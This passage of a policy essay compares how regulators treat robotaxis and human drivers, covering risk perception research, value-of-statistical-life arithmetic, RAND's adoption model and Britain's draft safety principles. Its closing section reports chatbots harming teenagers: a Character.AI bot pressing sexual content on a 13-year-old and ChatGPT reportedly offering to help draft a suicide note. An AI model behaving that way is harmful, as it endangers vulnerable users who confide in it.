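Because one accident can signal a wider risk, it can justify investigating the accident, requiring companies to report similar ones, and expanding a new fleet in stages. It can also justify a suspension when every car probably has the same dangerous fault and the company has not corrected it, as with Cruise's software after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

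These reasons weaken as the fleet drives more miles. A regulator who imposed the same restrictions after a first death at 220 million miles as after one at 5 million would ignore the evidence from the additional 215 million miles without a death.

Kalra and Paddock recommended planned adaptive regulation, in which rules change with the evidence. Regulators would start with pilot projects, review the results on fixed dates, and tighten or relax the safety requirements accordingly. Without fixed dates, the unequal treatment might continue after regulators have learned enough that it is no longer justified. Officials have little reason to relax a rule that annoys only one company, and another alarming video can always lead them to wait.

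The caution about Waymo can fade sooner for injuries on familiar city streets than for deaths or for driving in snow. A company that has just started deserves more scrutiny than Waymo, because Waymo's driving record is weak evidence about other companies' software. Waymo should face closer scrutiny again after a major redesign or a failed repair.

None of this supports a permanent rule that driverless cars must be several times safer than human drivers. Once a fleet's death rate is well established, uncertainty is no longer a reason to hold it to a stricter standard, so such a standard would need a different justification. Signal value also does not justify leniency towards human drivers, because officials already know enough to reduce drunk driving.

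## The case for accepting stricter treatment of new harms

Doubt about a technology's death rate can justify strict rules only until the technology has a long enough record. Some people would keep driverless cars under stricter rules than human drivers even once they have that record. They argue that people judge a risk by more than its death count, considering things such as whether those exposed agreed to it, who controls it, and whether they trust whoever is in charge. In their view, regulation in a democracy should reflect these values, so a government may legitimately be stricter with machines if its citizens want it to be.

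### Values and blunders

Paul Slovic's surveys are usually cited to support the first premise. In his 1987 article, Slovic argued that ordinary people often lack information about hazards but have a richer idea of risk than experts, whose assessments tend to omit legitimate concerns. He did not think his surveys showed that the public was irrational.

Cass Sunstein disagreed in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He wrote that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders", and he thought many public fears were blunders caused by mental shortcuts such as availability, which is judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind. He wanted expert officials, protected from political pressure, to decide more questions by weighing costs against benefits.

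Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that Sunstein had overlooked culture. They argued that people judge danger according to their view of how society should be organised. People who value private enterprise and established authority tend to think industry is safe, while those who see commerce as a source of inequality tend to think it is dangerous. Two people who argue about Waymo's safety may therefore really disagree about whether a rich company should run its cars on public streets. Kahan and colleagues argued that replacing such judgements with experts' cost-benefit calculations keeps people's ideas of a good society out of the law, as well as their mistakes.

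The two sides also disagree about emotion. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan contrasts the view that fear is a poor substitute for thinking with his own view that fear can help people recognise threats to what they value.

An experiment that Kahan and three co-authors published in 2017 shows how strongly values can affect the way people read numbers. Participants said what a small table of results showed. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half got it right, and people who were good with numbers did better. When it was about gun control and crime, being good with numbers helped mainly if the correct answer suited the person's politics. So people who reason well can disagree more than people who don't, which would be surprising if false beliefs about risk came only from mental shortcuts.

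However, anyone who misreads the gun-control table has still made a mistake about crime, whatever the cause. Sunstein similarly answered that cultural influence on beliefs was largely another result of people's limited reasoning, and deserved no more respect in law than other biases. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, responded that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's perceptions.

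Sunstein is more convincing about factual mistakes. If people want robotaxis restricted because they mistakenly believe the cars injure more people per mile than human drivers do, the restriction will not give them the safety they want. But people can want strict rules without believing this. Two residents can agree that Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and still disagree about whether the company should have needed the city's permission.

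Cost-benefit analysis deals badly with that kind of disagreement. Analysts estimate the value of safety partly by asking people what they would pay for it. Some people refuse to answer, or name an absurd sum, because they object to putting a price on safety at all. Analysts usually discard these answers, so the calculation leaves out people who reject its premise.

Kahan and colleagues conceded that their theory is also a good argument for Sunstein's programme. If people's fears express rival ideas of society, a law based on those fears sides with one group against another, and cost-benefit analysis may keep that conflict out of safety regulation. Robotaxis could set off such a conflict, because Americans seem to judge AI drivers mainly by what they already think of AI.

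### What people want once they know the numbers

One way to separate values from mistakes is to give people the facts and see whether they still want the same rules. The closest evidence comes from a British survey of 1,000 people by the consultancy DG Cities in December 2024, described in Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*. Asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, 92% guessed too low. The average guess was 11,402, and the official figure was 29,711.

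Only 37% of the same people would use a driverless car that was as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The share rose to 57% if the car was slightly safer, and to about three-quarters if it was much safer. If people are lenient towards human drivers because they underestimate the casualties, giving them accurate figures should narrow the gap between the standards they set for human drivers and for driverless cars.

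The British government commissioned a study that partly tested this. DG Cities and two other firms held six workshops, three for drivers and three for non-drivers, with a total of 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants heard the casualty figures, questioned an expert and discussed how safe driverless cars should be. According to the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), the figures mostly reinforced what people already believed. Those who thought most drivers were careful found the number of casualties proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who thought the opposite found it high. But a few people in Norfolk changed their minds and decided that most drivers were not careful.

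Most participants rejected the average driver as the standard for driverless cars. The share who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable standard rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, but they accepted it only once they understood that it was higher than the average. Participants therefore still wanted driverless cars to be better than an average driver after the workshops, which supports the first premise. The organisers may have encouraged the rise by showing them a chart that presented careful and competent driving as the "golden standard".

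Participants expected more of automated cars because a computer can see in every direction and does not get tired. Many of their reasons, like these, had little to do with consent or fairness. One non-driver in Leicester disagreed with expecting more of the cars, saying that "we give human drivers a certain level of leniency" and that automated cars should get the same chance.

Trust mattered more to the participants. When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and only 16 chose real-world records of crashes and injuries. Some said they would distrust anything directly from the companies. Participants also expected to need less proof once the cars were familiar, as they already did with planes. They mostly wanted independent checking and extra caution at the start, neither of which requires a permanently higher safety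 standard.

People may also demand less safety from driverless cars when deciding whether to allow them than when deciding whether to ride in one. In a second British survey, in February 2025, support for the widespread introduction of driverless cars almost doubled when people read that the cars would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% instead of leaving them unchanged. In the survey by Shariff and colleagues, few Americans said they would ride in a car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The surveys were in different countries and years, so the comparison is rough. Neither question made people choose between a stricter standard and the injuries that human drivers would cause until the cars met it.

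If the second premise is right and regulation should follow the public's values, it should also be much stricter with human drivers, because the Americans in the 2013 survey wanted ordinary cars to be several times safer. People who want strict rules for robotaxis seldom mention this. A legislator who cites those values against Waymo and then votes against lower speed limits is applying them only where that is easy.

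### Claims of identified people

Psychologists study whether people give more to identified victims. *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, collects arguments on both sides of the philosophical question of whether they should.

Johann Frick has defended the view that a policy must be justifiable to each person separately, given the risk that person faces when the decision is made. Suppose a mine employs 1,000 people and one of them is trapped underground. The company can pay for a rescue, or spend the same money on equipment that will prevent five deaths over the next year. The trapped miner will certainly die without help. Each of the others faces about a 0.5% risk, so each has a much weaker complaint than he does. Frick does not think justifiability to each person is all that matters, and preventing a large enough number of deaths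 could still outweigh the miner's claim.

The opposing argument is that a life is worth the same whether or not anyone knows whose it is. The bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler made this case in 2009 about AIDS programmes, where money for treating patients competes with money for preventing infections. If the mining company faces this choice every year, five miners die each year if it always pays for the rescue, compared with one if it always buys the equipment. Before the year begins, when nobody knows who will be trapped, every miner has good reason to prefer the equipment.

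Caspar Hare has examined the further difficulty that there may be no fact about which person a precaution saved, because the precaution changes many small details of what happens afterwards. That makes it hard to say who has a claim to the precaution, even though it lowers everyone's risk.

In practice, governments treat the two situations differently. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) notes that the US Department of Transportation recommended spending up to $9.4 million to prevent one expected death, but that most people would not apply such a limit to rescuing trapped miners. He suggests that the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more certain.

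This gives little support to stricter rules for robotaxis. The girl in Santa Monica has a strong claim to compensation and an honest account of what happened, but nobody is in the trapped miner's position when a regulator decides whether the cars may keep running. Each pedestrian faces a tiny risk from robotaxis and another from human drivers. Even on Frick's view, the regulator should compare those two risks, and on the available evidence the risk from human drivers is larger.

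### Who bears the risk

Pedestrians have not consented to either robotaxis or human drivers, so lack of consent alone cannot justify treating the two differently. It could do so only in combination with something else, such as an unfair division of the risk.

A new technology can reduce total harm and still make some people less safe. Suppose crashes in a town injure 80 people in cars and 20 cyclists a year. After driverless cars arrive, crashes injure 20 people in cars and 30 cyclists. Total injuries have fallen by half, but cyclists now face more danger for the benefit of people in cars, without having been asked.

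Software can shift risk in this way even when no crash is about to happen. Goodall describes a patent in which a self-driving car on a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, moves slightly away from the truck because hitting it would be worse. Over millions of miles, the small cars would have slightly more crashes and the trucks slightly fewer. Human drivers do this by instinct, but a company writes the rule in advance and applies it in every car. That is a good reason to make the company explain the rule publicly, as Goodall suggests.

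So far, people outside the cars seem to have benefited too. Waymo reports that over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, than human drivers would have had. If those figures are right, the typical pedestrian has less reason to object to a Waymo than to the car it replaced. Residents can still object that a company and a state agency made the decision without them, and making the cars safer would not resolve that objection.

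### The fear of a backlash

Stricter treatment also has a practical justification, whether or not the public's values are right. A few early deaths could turn people against driverless cars and lead to bans that cause more deaths than a slower, stricter introduction would have. Some organisations and individuals who advised the British government on its safety standard worried that a low standard would reduce public acceptance.

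Whether the argument works depends on how long a strict standard would delay the technology, how long a ban after an accident would last, and how much the standard would reduce the chance of a ban. Suppose the standard would delay robotaxis by one year, and a bad early accident might lead to a ten-year ban. If the standard reduces the chance of a ban from 15% to 3%, it avoids 1.2 years of ban on average, which is worth the delay. If it reduces the chance from 5% to 3%, it avoids only 0.2 years and does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable real ones.

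People who warn against regulating new harms more strictly usually cite nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies cancelled dozens of planned reactors, and coal plants, whose smoke kills people, went on supplying much of the country's power. But high costs had begun to stop reactor orders before the accident, so it is hard to say how many reactors the backlash prevented.

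The polio vaccine is a more hopeful case. In April 1955, soon after American children began to receive it, batches from Cutter Laboratories turned out to contain live virus. They paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. The government suspended vaccination, checked the manufacturers and tightened its testing. Vaccination resumed within weeks, and polio cases in the United States fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957. Parents' fear of polio probably helped vaccination recover. Few people are as frightened of human drivers, so robotaxis might recover less easily.

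The record of driverless cars suggests that a lasting ban is fairly unlikely. The share of Americans afraid to ride in one rose by ten percentage points around the time of Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 and later fell back. Cruise's service ended after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but Waymo kept growing in the same city. A fault shared by many cars could provoke a much larger backlash if it killed many people in one day, so the risk of backlash is a stronger argument for safeguards against such faults than for a general delay.

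### Aviation's standard

Families for Safe Streets, an American group that campaigns for people injured or bereaved in crashes, wants regulators to treat driverless cars more like airliners. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, describes the group's proposal, the Gain and Guard Rule. The cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across the conditions regulators approve them for, and no less safe than human drivers in any one of them. The group eventually wants them to be 100 times safer. Independent inspectors would certify a system before it carried passengers, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles.

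Conner argues that flying is up to 1,000 times safer than driving per passenger mile because governments decided to prevent disasters instead of responding to them. He compares using human performance as the benchmark to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no belt.

Waymo would pass on serious-injury crashes, since its reported rate is less than a tenth of the human rate. It would fail if all injury crashes counted, because that rate is between a sixth and a fifth of the human rate. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below a tenth of the human rate, a fleet would need to drive about 2.7 billion miles without a death. That would take more than 13 years at the pace Waymo reached in early 2026, so inspectors certifying a new system would have to rely on simulations and engineering evidence.

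The requirement that the cars never be worse than human drivers is easier to defend. It would stop a company from using a good record on sunny afternoons to offset dangerous driving in fog, and protect people who live where the cars perform badly. Regulators would have to allow for chance, though, since the IIHS finding that Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin rested on only two crashes.

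### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a safety standard for self-driving vehicles that is lower than the one Families for Safe Streets wants but higher than the average driver's level of safety. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use the roads. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall.

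The UK government published draft safety principles for automated vehicles on June 17, 2026, and the consultation closed on September 9, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft requires the vehicles to be as safe as a careful and competent driver, which is the minimum the Act allows. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) argues that a higher standard would delay the cars and their expected safety benefits. It also says that nobody has defined a higher standard that officials could measure, and that a draft United Nations regulation uses a similar test.

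The draft has no numerical target, because too few driverless cars operate in Britain to produce reliable statistics. Officials would instead look at a car's behaviour, such as how it anticipates hazards and whether it obeys traffic law. One of the ten draft principles is that the cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users, which would protect the cyclists in the imaginary town.

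The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving. Britain would therefore hold people and machines to the same standard but enforce it differently. A person can pass a driving test at 17 and drive carelessly for years before anyone intervenes, while a company has to satisfy officials before its cars carry anyone without a driver. Under the draft, any human drivers used for comparison should be sober, attentive and law-abiding, which the American benchmarks do not require.

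### The cost of strictness towards the safer option

The main objection to all these standards is that, until a car meets them, people still have to travel, and most will use something more dangerous. The table uses a distance over which average human drivers would have 100 injury crashes. The figure of 60 for careful and competent drivers is only illustrative, because the British test is not numerical.

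| Injury crashes of the driverless car | Safer than average | Careful and competent | Ten times safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 70 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 18, as Waymo reports | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 8 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

If the car with 18 crashes stays off the road until it would have no more than 10, average human drivers covering the same distance will have 82 more injury crashes than the car would have had. The people hurt in those crashes did not agree to the delay, so the argument from consent applies to them too.

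American airlines let children under two fly on a parent's lap, although a child is safer in a separate seat with a restraint. The NTSB wanted the FAA to require the seats. The FAA refused in 2005 because it expected some families to drive rather than buy another ticket, and more people to die on the roads than the seats would save in the air.

The objection matters more the longer a rule keeps safer cars off the road. Crash reporting and public explanations of how the software divides risk should cause little delay, and they address the distrust expressed in the British workshops. Independent certification could also be quick if the inspectors have enough staff and accept evidence from other countries. A requirement to be ten times safer is much harder to justify, because it could exclude a fleet that already has far fewer injury crashes than the drivers it would replace.

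## The case for regulating by lives saved

A pedestrian killed by a drunk driver loses as much as one killed by faulty software. People who want to regulate by lives saved therefore argue that the cause of a death should not affect how hard a government tries to prevent it, and that officials should put their effort wherever it will prevent the most deaths. Money and political attention are limited, so a government that spends heavily on a small hazard leaves people exposed to larger ones.

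Officials who regulate by lives saved can still investigate a minor robotaxi injury that might reveal a fault in a whole fleet. But they would give no weight to whether a person or a machine was driving, or to how frightening the accident looked on video. They would also have a reason not to be lenient towards human drivers wherever an affordable rule would save many lives.

### The value of a statistical life

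To compare rules, officials need to decide how much to spend to prevent one death. American agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is therefore $14.2 million, though nobody in the group has put a price on certain death. Economists often work from wages instead, by measuring how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work.

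The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and $9.4 million, the number Goodall cited, for 2014. The department has raised it to keep up with prices and incomes.

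The department applies one figure to every death, whatever the victim's age or income. In 2024, by contrast, the Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million. It abandoned the policy in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) quotes the economist Kip Viscusi, who had told it there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. Many parents would probably disagree with him, and anyone who thinks a child's death is worse than an adult's rejects part of the principle.

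The table compares two rules using invented costs and effects.

| | Extra sensors on robotaxis | Barriers on dangerous roads |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Deaths prevented per year | 2 | 200 |
| Value of those deaths prevented, at $14.2 million each | $28 million | $2.8 billion |
| Cost per death prevented | $50 million | $5 million |

The barriers cost ten times as much in total, but only their benefits exceed their cost. If a government could move the $100 million from sensors to barriers, it would prevent 20 deaths instead of 2. In practice, a robotaxi company would pay for the sensors and a state would pay for the barriers. Dropping the sensor rule would save the company $100 million, which it would not have to spend on roads. If it spent the money elsewhere, two more people would die each year, and no extra barriers would be built to offset those deaths.

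### The cost of a year of life

In the early 1990s, researchers at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis studied how much the cost of saving lives varied. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) used published estimates to work out the cost per year of life saved for 587 American measures, ranging from vaccinations to pollution controls. Counting years gives more weight to saving a child than to saving an 80-year-old.

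The typical medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, the typical measure to prevent injuries cost $48,000, and the typical control on toxic substances cost $2.8 million. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

Tammy Tengs, who led the work, and John Graham, the centre's director, then asked what Americans were losing through this pattern of spending. They estimated that the 185 measures with national figures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money first on the measures with the lowest cost per year of life would have saved about 1.23 million years, a gain they equated to some 60,000 more lives a year.

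Tengs gave an example in a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, a free-market research group. Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease, cost $236 per year of life saved, but a fifth of them went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to the screening would have added 192 years to the children's lives and made almost no difference to the plants' workers.

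Graham called the 60,000 deaths "statistical murder", and opponents of regulation often repeated the number. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the law professor Lisa Heinzerling checked the 185 measures used to calculate it. She found that 90 were environmental controls and that the Environmental Protection Agency had never put 79 of those into effect. The agency had often rejected them because they cost too much. No agency had even proposed the most expensive measure in the original study, a control on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved.

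Listing the costs of such measures does no harm, but taking money from a programme that doesn't exist can't save lives. Tengs answered that the study had allowed for this by asking experts how widely each measure was used, and that some companies might have adopted controls voluntarily. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, Heinzerling calculated that the study must have treated at least 59 of the 79 controls as partly in use. Companies seldom volunteer to spend millions of dollars for each year of life saved, so the 60,000 figure is not reliable.

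The wide range of costs is better established, and so is the finding that Americans neglected some very cheap measures. For example, doctors advised only about 80% of pregnant smokers to quit, although the advice saved more money than it cost. Governments could expand such measures without cutting anything else. Heinzerling also objected that the studies ignored benefits other than longer life, such as healthier rivers. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers by deaths alone would similarly leave out blocked fire engines and lost driving jobs.

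### Breyer's expert body

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, blamed the inconsistency on politics. In his book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that public alarm leads Congress to pass strict laws, that agencies then make cautious assumptions where the science is uncertain, and that their warnings cause more alarm. In one of his examples, repeated in a book review also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, the public worried a great deal about industrial pollution of rivers and hardly at all about radon, while the EPA's own experts ranked radon as the greater danger.

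Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of career civil servants who would compare hazards across agencies and direct effort to the worst hazards. They would have enough protection from politicians to resist a sudden scare. Pierce (2023), in *An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability*, supports a version of the plan built on the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that has reviewed the costs and benefits of major federal rules since 1981. Its staff of about 45 includes economists and lawyers but no scientists, and Breyer wanted to add scientists.

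As evidence that the office works well, Pierce cites estimates that the benefits of the rules it reviewed were about six times their costs. But most of those estimates were made before the rules took effect and, as Pierce says, agencies rarely go back to check them.

The main objection is that voters cannot remove such experts. Judge Stephen Williams, reviewing Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, quoted an observer's joke that Breyer would hand most problems to "a room full of people as smart as he is". Kahan and Slovic's complaint about Sunstein also applies, since the experts would decide which of the public's values count.

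Pierce answers that the president can dismiss the head of OIRA at any time, so voters keep control through the president. But that power also lets the president overrule the office's analysis after a frightening video, which is the kind of pressure Breyer wanted the experts to withstand. Elected officials could partly solve this problem by setting the general terms in public, such as the value of a statistical life, and letting experts apply them to each case without interference. The Department of Transportation already writes rules in roughly this way.

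Even a perfectly run OIRA would have had little influence on robotaxis, because it reviews proposed federal rules, and neither the Santa Monica investigation nor Cruise's suspension involved such a rule. States set speed limits and license drivers, so no single American office could weigh the regulation of human drivers against the regulation of driverless fleets.

Regulating by lives saved would sometimes favour strict rules for new technology. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year. At $14.2 million per life, preventing them would be worth $14.2 billion a year, even if no one had yet died. But nobody can estimate such a chance with any precision. If it were ten times lower or higher, the justified spending would be $1.4 billion or $142 billion. The method is much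 more reliable for cars, because people can estimate the risk from recorded crashes.

### What it costs to wait for safer cars

The best-known calculation of this kind for driverless cars comes from *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), which compares three policies. The first would let the public use driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver. The other two would wait until the cars were 75% or 90% safer.

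At its simplest, the arithmetic for any one year is:

lives saved = deaths expected without driverless cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in deaths per mile

Suppose 40,000 people would die on the roads in a year without driverless cars. Driverless cars would save 200 of those lives if they covered 5% of all miles and were 10% safer, and 28,800 if they covered 80% of miles and were 90% safer. Cars that are only slightly safer save few lives at first, so the case for admitting them early depends on how safe and widely used they become later.

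RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

| | Admit cars when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Public can buy the cars | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The 10% policy saved the most lives in the long term across all the futures. It also did so in the short term in "nearly all conditions", according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

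These results depend on assumptions that the researchers chose. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that users enter their own guesses about how quickly people will adopt the cars and how quickly the cars will improve, because the model predicts neither. In the two futures above, early sales make the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner. Most of the extra 520,000 lives saved seem to come from starting adoption 20 years earlier. If a strict standard delayed the cars by two years instead of 20, the delay would cause far fewer deaths.

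The argument also depends on the cars improving through public use. Kalra and Groves assumed that more miles on real roads would make the software safer sooner. If companies could learn nearly as much from simulations and test drivers, there would be less reason to allow cars that were barely safer than human drivers.

Extra driving could cancel the benefit of a small safety improvement. If cars are 10% safer per mile but people travel 11% further, about as many die as before. Streetsblog USA's *Autonomous cars Archives* includes a March 2026 report on research forecasting that driverless cars will increase driving sharply. This matters much less for a car as safe as Waymo's, which has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile. Total driving would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes returned to their old level.

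The arithmetic leaves out a public backlash, which Kalra thought could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She suggested that the right standard is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

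By 2026 events matched neither future. Waymo's cars were driving about 200 million miles a year, only about 0.006% of American driving, but they already met a 75% standard for injury crashes. The calculation is now most useful when applied to a stricter standard, such as the tenfold improvement that Families for Safe Streets wants.

### Stricter rules for human drivers

A government could treat human and machine driving alike by relaxing the rules for machines or tightening them for people. Most critics of the unequal treatment ask only for looser rules for machines. John Stossel wrote in Reason that politicians who delay driverless cars have "blood on their hands". The same charge would apply to politicians who reject an effective way to stop drunk driving, but Stossel proposed no new limits on human drivers.

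For the next few years, stricter rules for human drivers could save far more lives than looser rules for driverless cars. If Waymo doubled its yearly mileage, it would replace human driving that, at the national rate, causes about two deaths a year. Cutting American road deaths by 1% would save about 370 people a year. Looser rules for driverless cars could matter more in the long run, because fleets can grow and even the safest human drivers get tired.

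Cost-benefit analysis can support stricter rules as well as looser ones. Graham, whose phrase "statistical murder" had made him a hero to opponents of regulation, ran OIRA from 2001 to 2006. He argues from that experience in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that such analysis also helps officials defend life-saving rules, especially under a president who favours business.

Drink-driving detection offers the largest potential gain. About 12,000 Americans a year die in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Sensors that measure alcohol in a driver's breath or through the skin could stop the car from moving. If they cost $200 a car, equipping the 16 million new vehicles that Americans buy in a year would cost $3.2 billion. Valued at $14.2 million per death prevented, the benefits would cover that cost if the sensors prevented about 225 deaths over the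 vehicles' lifetimes. That is about 2% of the drink-driving deaths involving those vehicles, assuming one year's new vehicles eventually account for about one year's deaths.

False alarms are the main harm missing from that calculation. Americans make roughly half a billion car trips a day, so a sensor that wrongly blocked one trip in 10,000 would strand 50,000 sober people daily, some of them on their way to a hospital.

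In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue a rule by November 2024 requiring drunk-driving prevention technology in new cars. The agency asked for public comments in January 2024 but missed the deadline. The law gives carmakers at least two years to comply after a final rule, so no new car had to have the technology in 2026. Over the same period, NHTSA opened several investigations of Waymo.

Europe has gone further on speed. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include a system that warns drivers or eases off the accelerator when they exceed the limit, though they can override it. In the United States, California's governor vetoed a requirement for even a warning, and some states have focused on the worst offenders. A Virginia law passed in 2025 lets judges order drivers convicted of extreme speeding to fit a limiter, starting in July 2026. Such a law is easier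 to pass because it affects few voters, but it doesn't address most speeding.

Cities can slow drivers down by changing the streets. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how New York began redesigning intersections in 2014, adding features such as islands where pedestrians can wait. Total crashes and injuries rose in the first years, but deaths fell. Whether that was an improvement depends on how many minor injuries someone considers as bad as one death. Officials who use the value of a statistical life have to answer that question openly.

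Helsinki lowered its speed limits gradually over decades and had no pedestrian or cyclist deaths in 2019. From July 2024 to July 2025, nobody died on its roads at all. A city with only a few road deaths a year will sometimes have none by luck, so one such year proves little. But at the US national rate, an American city of Helsinki's size would have about 70 road deaths a year. Part of that gap comes from Helsinki's good public transport, which American cities could not copy quickly.

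A promising safety rule can still fail if drivers hate it. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, told Slotkin that the 1974 seat-belt device, which stopped cars from starting, felt patronising and that a heavy bag of groceries on a seat could set it off. An estimate of lives saved should therefore include the chance that legislators will repeal the rule.

### Being safe and feeling safe

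If public fears keep safer cars off the road, another approach is to change those fears. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, draws on medicine to argue that making something safe and making it feel safe require separate work.

Thomas Lee, a doctor who helped build the modern study of patients' experience, told Slotkin that patients often lost trust over things like a used bandage on the floor. Hospitals had assumed that good treatment would earn patients' trust, but patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, so they judge by what they can see. Slotkin compares the bandage to the Waymo cars that stopped during San Francisco's power cut. Waymo's fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that night without a crash, but people mostly saw videos of the stopped cars.

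The comparison is useful but too favorable to Waymo, because a row of stopped cars can delay an ambulance, while a bandage on the floor is harmless. Some of what Slotkin calls a problem of perception was a fault in the service that better communication would not have fixed.

Slotkin proposes that companies measure how safe people feel and publish the results, as American hospitals do. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began publishing patient surveys in 2008 and had tied hospitals' payments to them by 2012. A robotaxi survey would need to include pedestrians and cyclists, because passengers have already decided to trust the car. Officials would also have to prevent companies from earning good scores by making the cars look cautious without making them safer.

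He also wants companies to be candid about their mistakes. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors, explaining them and offering compensation when they were at fault. A 2010 study found that lawsuits fell and the hospitals settled claims faster. The study compared the years before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Even so, the result fits the case of Cruise, which hid its mistake.

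None of this shows that candour or surveys would make people judge robotaxis by their safety record. Slotkin notes that most Americans say they would be uncomfortable if a doctor relied on AI for a diagnosis, while over 90% of patients who have had AI-assisted screening report being satisfied. But those patients may be satisfied with the screening rather than with the AI, and people who dislike AI may have avoided it. In Axios' *How self-driving cars can gain the public's trust* (2023), experts said that more openness and tighter rules could raise trust in driverless cars, but no one appears to have tested this.

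The interventions that researchers have tested have had discouraging results. A lesson on drivers' overconfidence barely lowered the safety people demanded from machines, and one on the identifiable victim effect reduced gifts to the identified girl without increasing gifts to statistical victims. Both lessons were short, and years of riding in robotaxis might do more, but a government cannot count on persuading people to change these attitudes.

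The federal government can still collect better evidence. Slotkin wants it to make every company report its crashes per mile and by location, and to check the reports against police and insurance records. Companies already know how far their cars have driven, so the rule would cost them little. Regulators could then tell whether a fleet other than Waymo's was safer than the human drivers it replaced, and could restrict a dangerous one before it killed someone.

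## Using vivid harms to win rules for AI

Legislatures often pass rules in response to shocking accidents but seldom in response to estimates of lives saved, even though those estimates can show which rule would do the most good. A third answer to unequal regulation is therefore to publicise a striking AI incident and ask for rules that also cover quieter or larger dangers. This strategy needs a harm that people can picture, and outside cars, they can picture only some AI harms.

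### Suicides after chatbot conversations

Juliana Montoya of Colorado was 13 when she began using chatbots from Character.AI, whose customers create and talk to AI characters. She died by suicide in November 2023. In logs on her phone, one bot introduced sexual content, at first against her objections, and she confided in another about serious mental health problems. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes her case and counts at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots.

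The public knows several other victims by name. Sewell Setzer III died at 14 in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI bot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, confided in OpenAI's ChatGPT before he took his own life in 2025. NPR reports that the chatbot offered to help him draft a suicide note. Character.AI settled with the Montoya and Setzer families in January 2026, and the Raine family is suing OpenAI.

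Each death has an identified victim, a family that can speak about it and one company that made the product. Investigators can also read what the chatbot wrote, much as NHTSA could watch the video of Cruise's car.

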